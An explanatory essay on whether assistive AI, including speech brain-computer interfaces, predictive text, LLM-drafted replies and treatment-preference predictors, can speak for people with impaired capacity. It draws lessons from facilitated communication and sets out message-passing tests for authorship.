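# Can an assistive AI speak for a person with diminished capacity? Inferred preferences, autonomy and welfare

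## What does it mean to speak for someone who cannot decide or communicate?

Illness and injury can take away a person's ability to decide what she wants, her ability to communicate it, or both. Relatives and clinicians have long spoken for people in that position. Some machines now help by turning brain activity into speech or expanding a few typed letters into a sentence, and researchers have proposed others that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. What such a machine can properly do depends a good deal on which of these abilities the person has lost.

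One man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a form of motor neurone disease) is paralysed and has severely impaired speech, but he thinks clearly. He communicates through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. Electrodes record his brain activity when he tries to speak, and the BCI produces the words. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences and marked 92% of them as at least mostly correct.

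*Using a multidisciplinary approach to reveal decision-making capacity within acute care* (Maxwell, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) describes a 67-year-old woman in Dublin whose stroke left her with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which people speak fluently and with normal intonation but use many invented words and struggle to understand others. Hospital staff at first thought she was severely cognitively impaired. When she once said the word "church", someone took her to the hospital chapel, but she became agitated and went straight back to the ward. Later, with the help of pictures, written choices and a personal book of key words, she showed that she understood her condition and wanted to go home, where she now lives independently.

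The remaining case is invented, though the condition is common. A man with advanced dementia cannot follow a simple explanation, rarely finishes a sentence and, as far as anyone can tell, no longer weighs options. He still turns towards music and pushes away some foods.

These people have lost different abilities. Speech is the physical act of producing words. Language is the system of words and grammar that speech expresses. Cognition here means the understanding, memory and reasoning a person needs to have something to say. A device that restores the first man's speech gives him back most of what a listener needs to understand him. The woman's difficulty is with language itself, so a better voice would only have made her invented words clearer. She needed a way to communicate that didn't depend on language. For the man with dementia, no communication aid can express a decision he has not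 formed.

Brunasso, Maugeri and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Consent in Patients with Aphasia*, conclude that aphasia may in some cases mask the ability to decide rather than remove it. However, they found only nine relevant studies, most of them qualitative, and the Dublin case is one of the nine. Nobody knows how often patients like the one in Dublin have intact judgment. Aphasia can also come from degenerative brain disease, in which judgment may also be declining, and a test that relies on language cannot easily distinguish lost judgment from lost language.

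### Decision-making capacity

Medicine has a term for the ability at stake. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a particular decision and to express a choice. The psychiatrist Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, sets out how a doctor would check each of the four components:

- Expressing a choice: the patient can indicate which option she prefers, without reversing herself so often that nobody could act on it. She need not speak to do so.
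- Understanding: she can repeat in her own words what the doctor told her about her illness, the proposed treatment and the alternatives, including no treatment.
- Appreciation: she accepts that the information is about her, and can say what will probably happen to her under each option.
- Reasoning: she can compare the options and explain how she got to her answer. The test concerns the process, since patients keep the right to make choices that others find unreasonable.

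A patient can understand a medical warning without appreciating that it applies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who can repeat her surgeons' warning that she may die unless they amputate, but then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She does not believe the warning, so she lacks the capacity to refuse the operation. Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old with a gangrenous foot who also refuses amputation, because she feels her life has been long enough and would rather die whole. She has been confused at times and seems depressed, but if she grasps that refusal will probably kill her, and can weigh that, the decision is hers to make.

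Some people with locked-in syndrome (near-total paralysis with an active mind) lack only one component of capacity, the ability to express a choice. An assistive device can help them do that, but it cannot supply appreciation to someone who lacks it. A clear answer is also weak evidence that a person has the other components. *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication* cites an earlier finding that 82.4% of nursing home residents could state a simple treatment preference, though many could not understand the alternatives or appreciate the consequences.

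Capacity is judged separately for each decision, so a person can have it for one and lack it for another at the same time. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* describes someone who can agree to a single interview about her day centre but cannot decide whether to join a randomised drug trial. Although the underlying abilities come in degrees, the judgment has to be yes or no, because someone must have the final say and no one can have it partially.

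Where to set the threshold for capacity is a matter of policy as much as measurement. Appelbaum would count only patients at the very bottom of the range of ability as lacking capacity, and would require more ability when a mistake would do the patient more harm. Critics of this "sliding scale" object that ability does not change with the stakes. A cook who gets nine omelettes in ten right is just as good when a place at chef school depends on the next one. Defenders can accept this and reply that the threshold was always a decision about how much protection to give, which reasonably varies with the danger.

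Capacity also fluctuates. A sedating drug wears off between doses, and an unfamiliar room or a stranger can disorient someone with moderate dementia who copes well at home. Appelbaum therefore advises assessing patients at least twice, at different times, before finding that they lack capacity, and treating whatever is clouding their mind, such as fever or lack of oxygen. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of 160 psychiatric inpatients in which the share without capacity fell from 24.3% at admission to 5.4% at follow-up.

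Many hospital patients lack the capacity to make medical decisions. The review *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011) pooled 43 studies and found incapacity in 26% of inpatients on general medical wards, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) found it in 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric ones. A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to a third of medical inpatients lack capacity.

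The psychiatric figure is less certain. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites an earlier review in which a median of 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked capacity. Marcó-García and colleagues also conclude that most psychiatric inpatients can make treatment decisions, although the rate of incapacity ranged from 10% to 87% among studies that did not specify the treatment. Part of this variation comes from how capacity is measured. In one sample of 215 inpatients, a strict cut-off on a questionnaire classed 1.86% as wholly incapable, while the Irish legal criteria classed 34.9% as lacking capacity.

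Clinicians often miss incapacity, which leaves the person unprotected. The 2011 review found that they recognised it in only 42% of the patients who had it. Appelbaum describes five physicians who watched videotaped assessments and agreed no more often than chance would predict. Specific legal criteria improved agreement, but only to a moderate level. The Dublin patient shows the opposite error, in which staff take a capable person for an incapable one and so take away a decision that person is able to make.

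### Ways of deciding for others

If a patient lacks capacity for a decision, a surrogate, usually a relative, has to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of guidance. First comes any advance directive, which is a set of instructions the patient gave while she still had capacity. It may name a surrogate, state what treatment she would want, or both. Without a directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means trying to decide as the patient would have decided with capacity, based on her values and past choices. If nobody knows enough about her for that, or if she never had capacity, the surrogate decides in her best interests, meaning her overall good. In practice this has often meant fairly generic goods such as comfort and freedom from pain.

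The ranking rests on the idea that we should still respect a person's autonomy, her right to run her own life, after she can no longer exercise it. Advance directives and substituted judgment are attempts to honour that autonomy. The best-interests standard is based on beneficence, the duty to do people good.

In supported decision-making, the person still decides for herself, so it does not belong in this ranking. Others help her decide by using simpler wording or pictures, giving her more time, or having a trusted friend in the room. Maxwell and colleagues' patient got this kind of help. Their team used a pictorial assessment to find out whether she understood her stroke and what refusing or accepting long-term care would mean, and staff watched her learn to change her own colostomy bag. She could state her wishes, so nobody had to reconstruct them.

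Suppose the man with dementia catches pneumonia. His doctor can offer comfort care alone, antibiotic tablets in the nursing home, or hospital admission with any intensive treatment that follows. Twelve years ago he signed a directive refusing all life-prolonging treatment once he could no longer recognise his children, and now he can't. If the doctor follows the directive, he will receive comfort care alone.

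If he had never signed it, his daughter would go by what else she knew of his life. He took every treatment he was offered for a cancer at seventy and used to tell her that he would always want the extra month. Using substituted judgment, she would choose the hospital on that evidence. A surrogate who knew nothing of his past would have to apply best interests, and would see a man who enjoys music, swallows tablets without trouble and panics in strange places. That surrogate might well choose the tablets. Supported decision-making would not work here, because he could not decide even with help. If the woman with aphasia had the same pneumonia, pictures and written options might let her choose, and her choice would then determine the treatment.

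Unlike most cases, the example includes a usable directive. Many people never write one, and those that exist are often too vague for the decision at hand (Funer and Hempeler, 2026, *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Relatives then have to infer the person's preference from limited evidence, and they get it wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases, which is the main argument for asking a machine.

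### Transmitting, completing and predicting

An assistive system can play three roles. It can transmit a message the person has already formed, complete a partial message, or predict an answer without any present message from her.

The speech BCI comes closest to simply transmitting the user's words, but even its software influences what is said. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a system that estimates an English phoneme (a unit of speech sound) from the user's brain activity every 80 milliseconds. A series of language models, programs that have learned which words tend to follow which, then turns the phonemes into words on a screen, and a synthetic version of the user's own voice reads out the finished sentence. When the decoded phonemes contain errors, they can fit more than one sentence, and the language models favour the more likely one.

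A communication aid completes a user's message when the user types "tea" and it offers "Could I have a cup of tea, please?" People do this too. Whoever took the Dublin patient to the chapel had wrongly completed "church" into a request to go there. A machine given the same word could have made the same mistake in a fluent, polite sentence, and a listener would have had less reason to doubt it.

The leading proposals for predicting a patient's treatment choice are models called preference predictors. Funer and Hempeler trace two versions. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, then estimating an incapacitated patient's choice from the answers of people who resemble him. Brian Earp and colleagues later proposed a personalised version that further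 trains a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records. Doctors could question this model as a kind of psychological twin. Both versions work without any signal from the patient at the time of the decision.

The same device can shift from one role to another. A decoder like the one in the speech BCI combines how well each candidate sentence fits the signal with how probable the sentence was before any signal arrived, which is called the language-model prior. When the signal is strong, the fit determines the output. As illness or fatigue weakens the signal, the prior has more influence. With no usable signal, the software would be predicting, printing the sentence with the highest prior probability unless its designers had made it stay silent. The screen would look the same and the voice would still be the user's own. The role can also change without any decline in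 the user. A software update that adds suggested replies moves a cognitively healthy typist from transmission towards completion.

The users who need the machine to supply the most are often the least able to correct it. The man with ALS reads his sentences and marks the bad ones. The woman with aphasia did not realise, early on, that her own speech made no sense, so she might have accepted a sentence that was fluent but wrong. The man with dementia could not check anything.

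### Accuracy, authorship and authority

Asking whether any such output is "really her" conflates three questions that have different answers and require different kinds of evidence.

Accuracy is about whether the output matches what the person means or, if she is not currently trying to say anything, what she would have chosen. Authorship is about whether she formed the message and whether her signal determined what it says. Authority is about whether other people must act on it.

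An output can be accurate, authored by the patient, or authoritative without being all three. A predictor may correctly estimate that a patient would refuse dialysis, but the patient has not made that refusal. The woman who expects her gangrenous feet to heal has refused surgery herself, and her doctors have heard her correctly, but her refusal may lack the authority to stop the operation. A surrogate's consent has authority even though the patient did not give it.

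Accuracy is the easiest of the three to measure, within limits. In formal tests, the man with ALS tried to say words that researchers had put on a screen, so they could score the decoder's output, and it got more than 99% of the words right. In ordinary conversation only he knows what he meant, so the 92% figure for his sentences at home relies on his own reports. A user who cannot confirm or reject a sentence cannot provide that check, and fluent text is not evidence that the decoder got the meaning right.

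No test can measure how much authority a prediction should have. Rid and Wendler saw three possible uses for their predictor: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that holds unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that it contradicts the patient's values. Funer and Hempeler also mention a proposal to let an algorithm decide when a patient has no legal surrogate. The same model, with the same error rate, could serve in any of these roles, so choosing among them means deciding how far a probable preference should bind anyone. Funer and Hempeler argue that even a highly accurate prediction carries less weight than a choice the patient deliberately made.

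A person's present wishes still matter even when they lack authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many patients without capacity have strong desires that carers should accommodate where doing so causes no other problem. When the man with dementia pushes his food away, his carers have reason to find out what is wrong with it, even though he is not competently refusing nutrition.

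## How much of an assisted message comes from the machine?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows exactly how a decoder combines the user's signal, such as brain activity or a few typed letters, with the language-model prior:

P(message | signal) ∝ P(signal | message) × P(message)

The left side is the probability that she meant a certain message, given the signal. P(signal | message) is the probability that she would produce that signal if she did mean it. A speech BCI learns this from practice sessions in which she attempts sentences the researchers chose, so they know which brain activity goes with which words. P(message) is the language-model prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The decoder multiplies the two probabilities for each candidate message, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

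Suppose a woman with a speech BCI tries to say "Bring me my bills". The sounds b and p need almost the same mouth movement, and *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* found that errors tend to fall between sounds like these. So take "Bring me my pills" as the only other candidate, and suppose the language model gives "pills" a prior of 0.9 and "bills" 0.1. If her signal favours "bills" by 20 to 1, the products are 20 × 0.1 = 2 for "bills" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for "pills". "Bills" then gets 2 out of 2.9, or 69%. As the signal weakens, the result changes:

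| How far the signal favours "bills" | Product for "bills" | Product for "pills" | Probability of "bills" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| No information | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

At 2 to 1, her brain activity still points to "bills", but the screen shows "pills". The sentence is equally fluent in every row, although less and less of it depends on her.

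The decoder's arithmetic is correct. If people in her position do mean "pills" nine times in ten, a decoder that follows the prior when the signal is poor will make fewer mistakes overall, but those mistakes will mostly affect unusual requests. A designer could reduce the harm by showing both sentences whenever their probabilities are close, though this would slow her down.

Many decoders also let engineers set how much weight each source gets. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, studied what the best setting is. They analysed recordings from 13 trained musicians who either listened to two short poems or imagined them. The recordings came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The researchers gave each candidate word a combined score:

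score = (1 − α) × neural score + α × language-model score

The decoder ranks words using a weight, α, that runs from 0 (brain data only) to 1 (language model only). Imagined speech gave a weaker signal than listening. With brain data alone, the decoder's top guess was right 7% of the time for imagined speech and 14% for listening. The most accurate α was also higher for imagined speech, meaning the decoder did best when it relied more on the language model. When the researchers gave the language model the correct preceding words, accuracy kept rising until α was close to 1, and the brain data added little.

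When the researchers trained the decoder on language alone, without the sound of the poems, it scored above chance on a recording made up entirely of zeros, because it defaulted to frequent words. Adding the sound to the training fixed this. The study used only two poems, a closed list of words and known word boundaries, so its percentages are weak evidence about conversation. But Bayes' rule predicts the shift towards the language model, and the shift also appeared with a second language model. Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that future BCIs should rely more on linguistic context when the neural evidence is uncertain. That would probably make them more accurate, and it would increase the machine's share of the message when the user's signal is weakest.

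### Word prediction, abbreviations and drafted replies

Word prediction leaves most of the message to the user. She types "I'd like some w" and picks "water" from a list, or ignores the list and keeps typing. Even this small saving matters, because some text-based aids produce about 2 words per minute, while people speak at over 150, according to *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026). Designers have long wanted to predict whole utterances, which large language models may make possible. Frisch and colleagues call these "big swing" predictions and point out that a tired user may accept more of them, and that a system could offer more as she tires. That would spare her effort, but a tired user also has less energy to reject a sentence that is only roughly what she meant.

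Software that expands abbreviations supplies more of the message. The user types the first letter of each word, and the software fills in the rest. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) gives the example "h-w-t-g-o-a-p", which could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". Both sentences are grammatical and match every letter, so if the software picks the wrong one, neither it nor a listener can detect the mistake from the sentence alone.

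Researchers tested how much context helps a language model expand abbreviated sentences. They varied how much information the model received about the scene, the objects in it, and the speaker's purpose and emotions, and the model returned five candidates for each sentence. On invented scenes with full context, at least one candidate matched the intended meaning about 88% of the time. On opening lines from real conversations about photographs, the best result was 73%, about double the rate without context. Removing information about emotion lowered accuracy in those conversations.

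These figures are probably optimistic. In the invented scenes, a model wrote each sentence to fit a chosen emotion and purpose, and the researchers gave that emotion and purpose to the model doing the expanding. A real device would have to infer how its user felt and what she wanted to achieve, and could get both wrong. Another language model judged whether each candidate had the right meaning, though the person who meant it would be the best judge. The top-five score also assumes that the user can read five sentences, compare them and recognise the one she meant. At 88%, about one message in eight would still have no correct option on the list.

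Software can also draft a whole reply before the user has typed anything. Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. He moves a cursor by imagining movements of his hand and jaw, so the implant transmits only his pointing and clicking. His words often come from a chat app, which he describes in Fox News' *Brain implant enables ALS patient to communicate using AI*. The app listens to the conversation and offers him replies written by Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. A clone of his old voice speaks the reply he picks.

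Smith also answered questions on X, Musk's social media platform, by giving Grok some text and asking it to write full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said, as quoted in Tangermann's *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*. Another time, when a friend wanted a gift idea for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose the AI's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he later called creative and funny.

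Smith's claim to responsibility is reasonable. Politicians answer for speeches that other people wrote, and he can read a draft, reject it and type something else. But being responsible for a message doesn't show how much of it he formed. In his answers on X, he gave Grok text to work from. By contrast, the model generated the carrot joke, and he chose to send it. If an app offers four replies, choosing one conveys at most two bits of information, and the rest of the reply comes from the model. The choice can still matter a great deal to him, since a quick joke keeps him in a conversation that would otherwise have moved on.

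The menu also limits Smith in a way that is hard to see, because he may settle for a suggestion close to what he wanted rather than take much longer to produce a reply that Grok did not offer. Tangermann adds that Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot's maker and the platform, and asks whether Musk could influence Smith's answers. Tangermann gives no evidence that this has happened, but the owner of a drafting system could influence a user's replies through what the system tends to suggest, without altering any individual reply.

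### Speech BCIs

Speech BCIs have no fixed place in this order, because the machine's share depends on how strong the signal is.

The best current results come from people with electrodes implanted in the brain. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported the first large-vocabulary decoding, in a participant with ALS who could no longer speak intelligibly. The system decoded her attempted speech at 62 words per minute. The man with ALS from the home study, whom UC Davis Health (2026) identifies as Casey Harrell, began using his BCI that year. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that a BCI could decode sentences people only imagined saying.

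The table gives word error rates, which count every word the decoder got wrong, left out or added, as a share of the words intended.

| Study | Participants in real-time tests | Task | Error with 50 words | Error with 125,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* | 1, ALS | Attempted speech | 9.1% | 23.8% |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | 1, ALS (Harrell) | Attempted speech | 0.44% on first day | 9.8% on second day, later 2.5% |
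| Kunz and colleagues | 3, ALS or stroke | Inner speech | 14–33% | 26–54% (two participants) |
| *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* | 1, ALS (Harrell) | Attempted speech | – | Under 1% voiced, 3.5% silent |

Some participants took part in more than one study, so these results come from very few people. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan et al., 2026) also warns against pooling scores from different set-ups. A sentence on a screen may be a word-for-word transcript, a choice from a short list or a reconstruction of the gist, and a good score means something different in each case.

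Comparing error rates before and after the language model is applied gives some idea of how much it adds. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that in the 2023 study the decoder got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before any language model corrected them. If those errors fell at random, a four-phoneme word would be decoded correctly only about 42% of the time. After the language model was applied, fewer than a quarter of the words were wrong. The calculation is rough, because errors cluster, but it suggests that the language model repaired a large share of the words. Vocabulary size matters too. The same participant's error rate was much lower with a 50-word list because the list rules out every other word.

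Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no external language model. The system got 23.8% of characters wrong on recordings from a participant with ALS, and most of the errors came from misplaced gaps between words. So the brain data carry a good deal of the message, although the output would take effort to read. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) argues that much of the recent improvement on a standard brain-to-text benchmark came from language modelling, and less from better signal extraction.

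How much the language model can add also depends on what the system decodes. If it decodes sounds, it has to find words that fit them. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that when a system decodes something more abstract, such as meaning, the language model may outweigh the neural evidence. Many different sentences can express roughly the same meaning, so the neural signal rules out fewer of them.

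In conversation at home, Harrell averaged 56 words per minute, and he told UC Davis Health that the BCI lets him communicate "more in my natural way of communicating than any other technology". The system got more than 99% of his voiced words right in copying tests, but it got only 53.3% of the sentences he composed himself completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9%, rated 26.1% mostly correct and marked the rest as wrong.

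Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If the system had got 99% of the words right and errors were random, about 90% of sentences that long would have been perfect. Harrell marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together, which lowers the score. Fatigue, speed and topic also affected accuracy. Even so, the gap suggests that copying tests overstate how well a BCI conveys what someone freely chooses to say.

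Some of the wrong sentences look normal. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* lists "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which Harrell rated mostly correct, and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment", which he rated incorrect. At the end of each sentence, a large language model rescores the candidate word sequences, which helps the system choose natural English but doesn't help a listener spot mistakes. The software later trains on the sentences Harrell confirms, so his checks keep it from gradually learning its own mistakes.

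Over time Harrell switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently, which tired him less. In tests, mouthing was faster, at about 50 words per minute against 31, but the error rate rose from under 1% to 3.5%. Inner speech takes even less physical effort, which is partly why the four participants studied by Kunz and colleagues preferred it to attempted speech. Imagining a word produced a similar but weaker neural pattern than attempting it, and with the full vocabulary at least a quarter of the words were wrong. The users who would benefit most from a low-effort BCI may therefore have to rely more on the prior.

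The same study raised the possibility that a BCI could print things its user never meant to say. Two participants counted coloured shapes without any instruction to use words, and the decoder detected numbers that tended to rise as they counted. An ordinary language model might have produced that pattern by itself, since "four" often follows "three". The researchers instead used a model that was limited to numbers and predicted each one independently of those around it, so the rising order had to come from the participants' brains.

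When the same team asked people to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder mostly produced gibberish with the occasional plausible phrase. The researchers declined to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether they matched the participants' thoughts. They also built two safeguards, one that trains the decoder to ignore inner speech and another that keeps the system locked until the user imagines a keyword.

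### Which users have tried these systems

Nearly all this evidence comes from people whose muscles are failing but whose thinking is largely intact. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the main clinical need in those terms. Harrell had the maximum score on a short cognitive test during the first eight months. Smith's account is one capable user's report of his own habits, without a controlled test. Lacosse and colleagues used simulated input and no communication-aid users.

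*Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the systems on people with a different kind of impairment. The study involved eleven people with aphasia, eight of whom tried four prototypes that used AI to help with grammar, errors and word-finding, and with pictures for checking meaning. The tools showed promise, though they sometimes produced something the user had not intended. Six of those eight said they could speak in complete sentences or hold conversations, so most were better able than many people with aphasia to notice when a message didn't match what they meant. The study did not test whether the tools work for people whose judgment is impaired.

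The interviews show why results from people with ALS may not carry over to people with aphasia or dementia. One man with severe aphasia wanted sugar but said "coffee", and his mother worked out what he meant. A woman wanted to meet on Wednesday but said Monday. A text predictor would probably have produced polite requests for coffee and a Monday meeting. The difficulty is in estimating P(signal | message), because the relation between a particular person's words and her meaning may be irregular. Harrell's decoder could learn this relation for him because he can read a sentence, try to say it and mark the result. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do any of these things, which would leave the designers without a reliable record of intended messages for training the system.

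None of these studies tested a system on people with dementia, and the existing suggestions for handling uncertainty would not protect them much. Frisch and colleagues propose that software should give the language model less weight when the user makes many corrections, while Maghsoudi and colleagues would give it more weight when the user's signal is weak. A user with dementia might give a weak signal and never correct anything. A system that followed both suggestions would then rely more and more on the language model, and the lack of corrections would look like satisfaction. To find out whether the user was contributing anything, someone would have to ask for information that the machine could not guess.

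## How can one test whether a message is the person's own?

In the 1990s, researchers tested facilitated communication by asking for information that the helper could not guess. The helper in this technique was a person rather than a machine.

The helper, called the facilitator, supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of someone who speaks little or not at all while that person points to letters or types. The technique emerged in the 1970s and reached the United States around 1990, and many families of autistic children there took it up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Controversial spelling therapy gets a new read from RFK Jr.’s team* (2026), the idea was that severely autistic people were intelligent and literate but trapped in bodies they could not control, and so needed physical help with spelling. With a facilitator, many of them seemed to write fluent sentences.

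Facilitators could believe they were only steadying the hand, because people can make small movements without intending or noticing them. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect. Players at a Ouija board rest their fingers on a pointer and feel it glide from letter to letter, although none of them means to push it. A facilitator who expects the next letter to be "e" may press slightly towards it. Because her hand is resting on someone else's, it feels to her as if he moved.

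The mistake could do serious harm. Some messages accused fathers and other relatives of sexual abuse, and many of these accusations were false. In 2012 Boynton, a former facilitator, published her "confessions" about the damage the technique can do.

### The message-passing test

A message-passing test checks whether a person can convey something that the helper doesn't know. It works roughly like this:

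1. The researcher picks a task the person should find easy, such as naming a picture of a familiar object, and lets the pair practise.
2. She shows the person one picture and the facilitator another, so that neither can see the other's. In some trials the pictures match. In others they differ, or the facilitator sees nothing. The pair don't know which kind of trial they are in.
3. The facilitator helps the person type the name of what he saw, in their usual way.
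4. The researcher compares the answer with both pictures.

If the man saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, "key" is evidence that the words come from him and "cup" that they come from her. He doesn't need to answer correctly every time. If the researcher draws each picture at random from a set of 20, lucky guesses would produce three or more correct answers in ten trials only about 1% of the time, so a man who can convey his own answer half the time would usually score clearly better than chance.

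In tests of facilitated communication, people answered correctly only if their facilitators knew the answers, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, traces studies of facilitator influence from Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) to Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014). The 2014 study analysed 11 cases, and *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that the author is overwhelmingly the facilitator.

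Ralf Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the experiments for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication in *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). They found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control" and concluded that facilitated communication has no validity. Hemsley and Bryant's team, which included Schlosser, then searched for later papers and found 18, none of which tested authorship. Fifteen were commentaries, 14 of them critical. The other three were qualitative studies whose researchers analysed facilitated messages as if the disabled person had written them, without first checking.

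Proponents object that testing is unethical and makes people so anxious that they fail. But a man too anxious to spell should also do badly on trials with matching pictures, since he can't tell which trials those are. Anxiety also doesn't explain why he would type "cup" after seeing a key. Others find the demand for proof disrespectful. The speech therapist Elleseff (2026), in *Whose Voice Is It?*, replies that the aim is to keep someone else's words from replacing a disabled person's own.

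### The dispute over letter boards

The debate is now mostly about two newer methods, the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. In both, a helper holds a letter board or tablet and gives prompts without touching the speller's hand. The helper therefore can't guide the hand, but can still influence the message by shifting the board, prompting at the right moment, or deciding which letter a vague jab was meant for. Critics compare this to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to slight, unintended movements by his questioners.

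The popular podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* came close to running a message-passing test by accident. The host showed a speller and a helper two different things, and the speller typed what the helper had seen. The podcast presented this as telepathy, but researchers in the 1990s experiments would have counted the same answer as the facilitator's.

The founders of both methods have declined to let researchers test them in this way. Schlosser's team looked at 108 studies that mentioned rapid prompting and found none that tested who wrote the messages. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that the team's new review screened 5,856 studies and again found no adequate test. One team ran blinded tests with a mother and her minimally verbal son, and found no evidence of authentic communication. The paper was due to appear in 2018, but the mother revoked her consent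 because she believed people could identify her.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child uses Spelling to Communicate, argues that the new review was bound to find no eligible studies. It admitted only message-passing studies and excluded eye-tracking, analysis of movement and analysis of writing style. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026) adds that the reviewers had written in advance that they expected to find few studies or none. Jaswal is right that a review that finds no studies can't show that a method fails. Schlosser and other critics acknowledged this to The Transmitter when discussing their earlier review.

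Jaswal's best-known evidence is a 2020 eye-tracking study, which he says shows that letter-board users "were spelling their own thoughts". Someone who looks for each letter before pointing to it seems to be choosing it. Katharine Beals, who co-wrote the new review, replied that the study does not establish agency. A glance shows that the speller took part in selecting the letter, but a helper's cue could have guided her eyes as well as her finger. To rule that out, researchers would have to keep the answer from the helper, as they do in a message-passing test.

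People who began with a helper and now type alone give proponents better evidence, because there is little reason to doubt that the words they type alone are their own. But this does not show who wrote their earlier messages, or who writes the messages of people who never learn to type alone. Jaswal told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only a handful of the couple of hundred spellers he has met can type independently.

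The two sides still disagree. In April 2026 a US federal autism panel, whose members include two spellers, passed a resolution calling "robust" communication programmes essential. In June the National Autism Center (2026) described the letter-board methods as discredited techniques under new names. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor who edits an autism journal, thinks both sides are too dogmatic. He believes some people may benefit from the methods and wants message-passing tests with enough participants to identify them.

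For now, a letter-board message is weak evidence of what the speller thinks. Noah Simmons, a 17-year-old, typed "I have a say. Im human now" on a keyboard his mother was holding. She accepts that whoever holds the board could be steering the words. People who dismiss the message are ignoring Noah if he wrote it, but if he didn't, people who believe it are listening to someone else and may stop looking for what he wants.

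### Language models as facilitators

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some communication aids could repeat this history. They use casuistry, which means judging a new case by comparing it with a similar one that people have already settled. They compare facilitated communication, the settled case, with an aid whose language model takes its prompts from another person or from the device itself, instead of from the user.

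They demonstrated this with ChatGPT. In one exchange, the chatbot replied to someone talking about rain and a pub crawl. Its replies would have passed for good conversation, although no user had contributed to them. In another, it was given a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel Comics and Manchester City, and told to speak for her. Each time someone typed "next", it produced another friendly remark about her supposed interests. A well-meaning relative could write such a profile and still describe the person inaccurately.

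Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that every aid with a language model works like facilitated communication. The analogy is closest when the user cannot understand or reject the device's output. It is much weaker for someone like Bradford Smith, who can refuse Grok's draft and type his own reply, because most people who depended on a facilitator had no separate way to object.

Software is also much easier to test than a human helper. A facilitator can't set aside what she knows or list the expectations that moved her hand. Engineers can log everything a model receives, withhold or randomise any part of it, and rerun the same signal from the user hundreds of times. However, a model trained on a user's past messages would still hold information about her after her profile was deleted, so testers would have to replace the model as well. A commercial supplier might also refuse access to the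 logs.

### A message-passing test for software

Suppose a woman uses an aid that listens to the room, stores a profile of her tastes and turns a few eye movements into a sentence. A tester shows her a picture that the device can't see and asks what it was. The tester can then change what the model receives:

| Change | If the message comes from her | If it comes from the software |
|---|---|---|
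| Hide the conversation and profile | Same meaning, perhaps less fluent | Vague or generic sentences |
| Supply false context | She still names her picture | The sentence follows the false context |
| Replace her signal with noise | Gibberish, or no output | Fluent, plausible sentences continue |
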